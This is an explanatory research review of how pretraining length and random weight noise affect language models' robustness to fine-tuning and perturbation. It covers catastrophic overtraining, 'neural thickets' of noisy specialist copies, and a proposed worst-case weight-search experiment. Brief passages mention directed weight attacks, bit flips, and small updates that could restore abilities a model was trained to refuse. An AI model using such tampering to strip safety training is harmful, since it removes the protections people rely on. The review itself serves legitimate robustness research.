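Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found that longer pretraining can make a model worse after fine-tuning, an effect they call catastrophic overtraining. They compared versions of a billion-weight model, OLMo-1B, saved after different amounts of pretraining. The version trained on 3 trillion tokens was better at first than the one trained on 2.3 trillion, but after they fine-tuned both to follow instructions, it scored up to 3 percentage points lower on that task and about 2 points lower on some tests of reasoning and knowledge.

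The saved versions also differed in their learning rates, so Springer and colleagues trained smaller models, with 15 to 90 million weights, and always lowered the learning rate to zero by the end of training. They measured damage by perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. For noise of a given strength, the damage grew steadily with the number of training tokens. It also grew when they fine-tuned every version with the same learning rate. As training went on, the disturbed model at first improved, then got worse once the damage grew faster than the undisturbed model improved. This decline began earlier with stronger noise or larger fine-tuning steps.

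Chen and colleagues report that basins gradually widen during pretraining, which seems to contradict this result. Both findings can be true because the studies use different scores. Suppose a well-trained model gives the right answer a probability of 99%, and noise lowers this to 80%. The loss rises by 0.21, but the answer is still right. A less trained model might give the right answer 45% and a wrong one 43%. If noise swaps these probabilities, the loss rises by about 0.05, but the answer becomes wrong. Longer training could therefore make a model's probabilities more sensitive to noise but its final answers less sensitive.

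Springer and colleagues' result is unlikely to be an artifact of using perplexity. If noise raises the loss by 0.1, perplexity rises by 3.5 for a model whose loss was 3.5, but by only 2.1 for one whose loss was 3.0. Longer training lowers the loss, so the same increase in loss would look smaller in the longer-trained models, not larger.

The noise scales differ too. Chen and colleagues add noise of the same strength to every weight, Springer and colleagues scale it to the weights' typical size before training, and Peng and colleagues scale it to the current size of each layer. The first two scales stay fixed during training, so the choice between them doesn't obviously reverse the trend, though it changes how the noise is distributed among the layers. Peng and colleagues' scale would increase if the weights grew during training, which could make a longer-trained model look more fragile than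 it would under the other two.

Model size may also matter. Chen and colleagues found no clear basin in a model with 500 million weights, while the basin of a 32-billion-weight model was nearly twice as wide as that of a 7-billion-weight model. Springer and colleagues ran their controlled tests on much smaller models, and did not find catastrophic overtraining in 7-billion-weight OLMo models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. But that is only about 430 tokens per weight, compared with about 3,000 for OLMo-1B and more than 4,000 for the most heavily trained 30-million-weight model. Larger models may be more resistant, or they may not have trained for long enough relative to their size. Measuring both kinds of score on the same saved versions of each model would separate these explanations.

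Watts and colleagues confirmed that ordinary models become more sensitive with longer training. They also found that curvature in the direction of fine-tuning rose, though more slowly with SAM. In their 60-million-weight models, further ordinary pretraining eventually increased forgetting on three of the five datasets, but the SAM models kept improving throughout the range tested. This resembles the forests in which a slightly different goal removed most of the fragility with little loss of performance.

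Catastrophic overtraining fits the idea that optimization can produce fragility, but the trade-off is between performance and robustness. As the model's undisturbed performance improved, it became less tolerant of both noise and fine-tuning, so it did not gain one kind of tolerance by losing the other.

### Does random noise uncover useful skills?

A model can keep the same average score under noise while its individual abilities change. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, added random noise of 0.001 to Qwen2.5 models and found that some noisy copies did better than the original on particular tasks. Such copies were more common around larger models. Most improved on one task and got worse on others, and Gan and Isola describe large models as surrounded by dense "thickets" of these specialists.

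A minimum can be flat for the pretraining loss without being flat for each task. For example, if noise raises the score on one task from 60% to 65% and lowers the score on another from 60% to 55%, the average stays at 60%.

Gan and Isola used this to improve models. They tested up to 5,000 copies of a model, each with random noise added to its weights, on sample problems, then kept the best 50 and had them vote on the answer to each new problem. The method was competitive with standard reinforcement learning. With a 3-billion-weight model, it reached 86.7% on a set of school maths problems. Fixing the format of answers that were otherwise right accounted for 19.0 percentage points of the improvement, and solving problems that the original model had got wrong accounted for 12.3.

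Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the gains but dispute the explanation. They added random numbers to a model's scores for each possible next token, leaving its weights unchanged. Each copy of the model kept its random numbers fixed across questions. After the same selection and voting, this raised a 7-billion-weight model's accuracy on a harder maths test from 63.3% to 81.3%, while an equally large search over noisy weights reached 74.7%. With 5,000 copies per method, the two methods showed no statistically significant difference in 22 of 28 combinations of model and task, and each did better in three of the other six.

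Dufour and colleagues conclude that the gains come from producing varied answers, selecting good copies and voting. For strong models, voting over ordinary random samples of a model's answers did about as well. Selection mattered more for weak models because it filtered out unreliable copies. They don't rule out useful specialists near the original weights, but their results show that the gains can be explained without them.

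Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) offer a possible explanation for both findings in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*. They studied how fine-tuning changes the signals inside 18 language models and found that most of the change was the same for every input. Learning one constant shift for each layer raised average accuracy on 17 tasks from 62.0% to 74.6%, while a standard fine-tuning method with about a hundred times as many trainable parameters reached 74.5%. On this view, the original model already has most of the skills, and a shift in the right direction brings them out. Random noise may sometimes produce such a shift.

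Gröger and colleagues' results may also help to explain the gap between noise and fine-tuning. Random updates of the same form also pushed most inputs in a common direction, but that direction was almost unrelated to the one that improved the task. A trained update can be much smaller because it pushes the model in the direction that changes its behaviour most. A small update might be enough to restore an ability that a model still has but has learned to hide or refuse to use.

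This dispute affects how to interpret harmless noise, but it doesn't directly affect the trade-off. The best 50 of 5,000 random changes are no longer random once someone has picked them for their effect. Picking the most damaging ones would be a directed attack, though a weak one, because random changes hardly move the weights along the steep directions.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies searched for the most damaging weight change in both a noise-trained model and an equally good ordinary model. Chen and colleagues ran their worst-case search on ordinary models, and tested their noise-trained models with noise and fine-tuning. Watts and colleagues measured the curvature along the path of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can't replace the search because it changes the weights to lower the loss on new examples, and damages old abilities only as a side effect. Noise training could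 reduce forgetting in every fine-tuning test and still make the loss steeper in a few directions.

Researchers would train several pairs of models, one with Gaussian weight noise and the other without. They would choose versions with the same loss before any weight change, as Watts and colleagues did for SAM. For each model, they would then look for the shortest weight change that raises the loss by a fixed amount, such as 0.5. If a shorter change is enough in the noise-trained models, noise training has produced a trade-off between robustness to random changes and robustness to directed ones.

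The search would have to start at much shorter distances than Chen and colleagues used, because every model in their search had already failed at the first step. It should also use several methods and starting points, since gradient-based searches made some image classifiers look more robust than they were. Even a thorough search can miss the shortest harmful change, so both models should be searched equally.

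The scale of the weights could distort the result. Many networks rescale a layer's output to a standard size, so doubling all the weights in that layer leaves the network's answers unchanged but halves the effect of noise of a given strength. A network might therefore learn to tolerate noise partly by growing larger weights. Researchers should report the size of each change both in absolute terms and relative to the size of the weights. They could also count how many weights an attack alters, since flipping a single stored bit can turn a weight of 0.01 into an enormous number.

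Adding noise to only half of the layers would show whether the weak points move with the training noise, and testing larger models would show whether spare capacity reduces any trade-off. Chen and colleagues put the cost of their comparison of small models at about $4,000, so most university laboratories should be able to afford a first version of the experiment.
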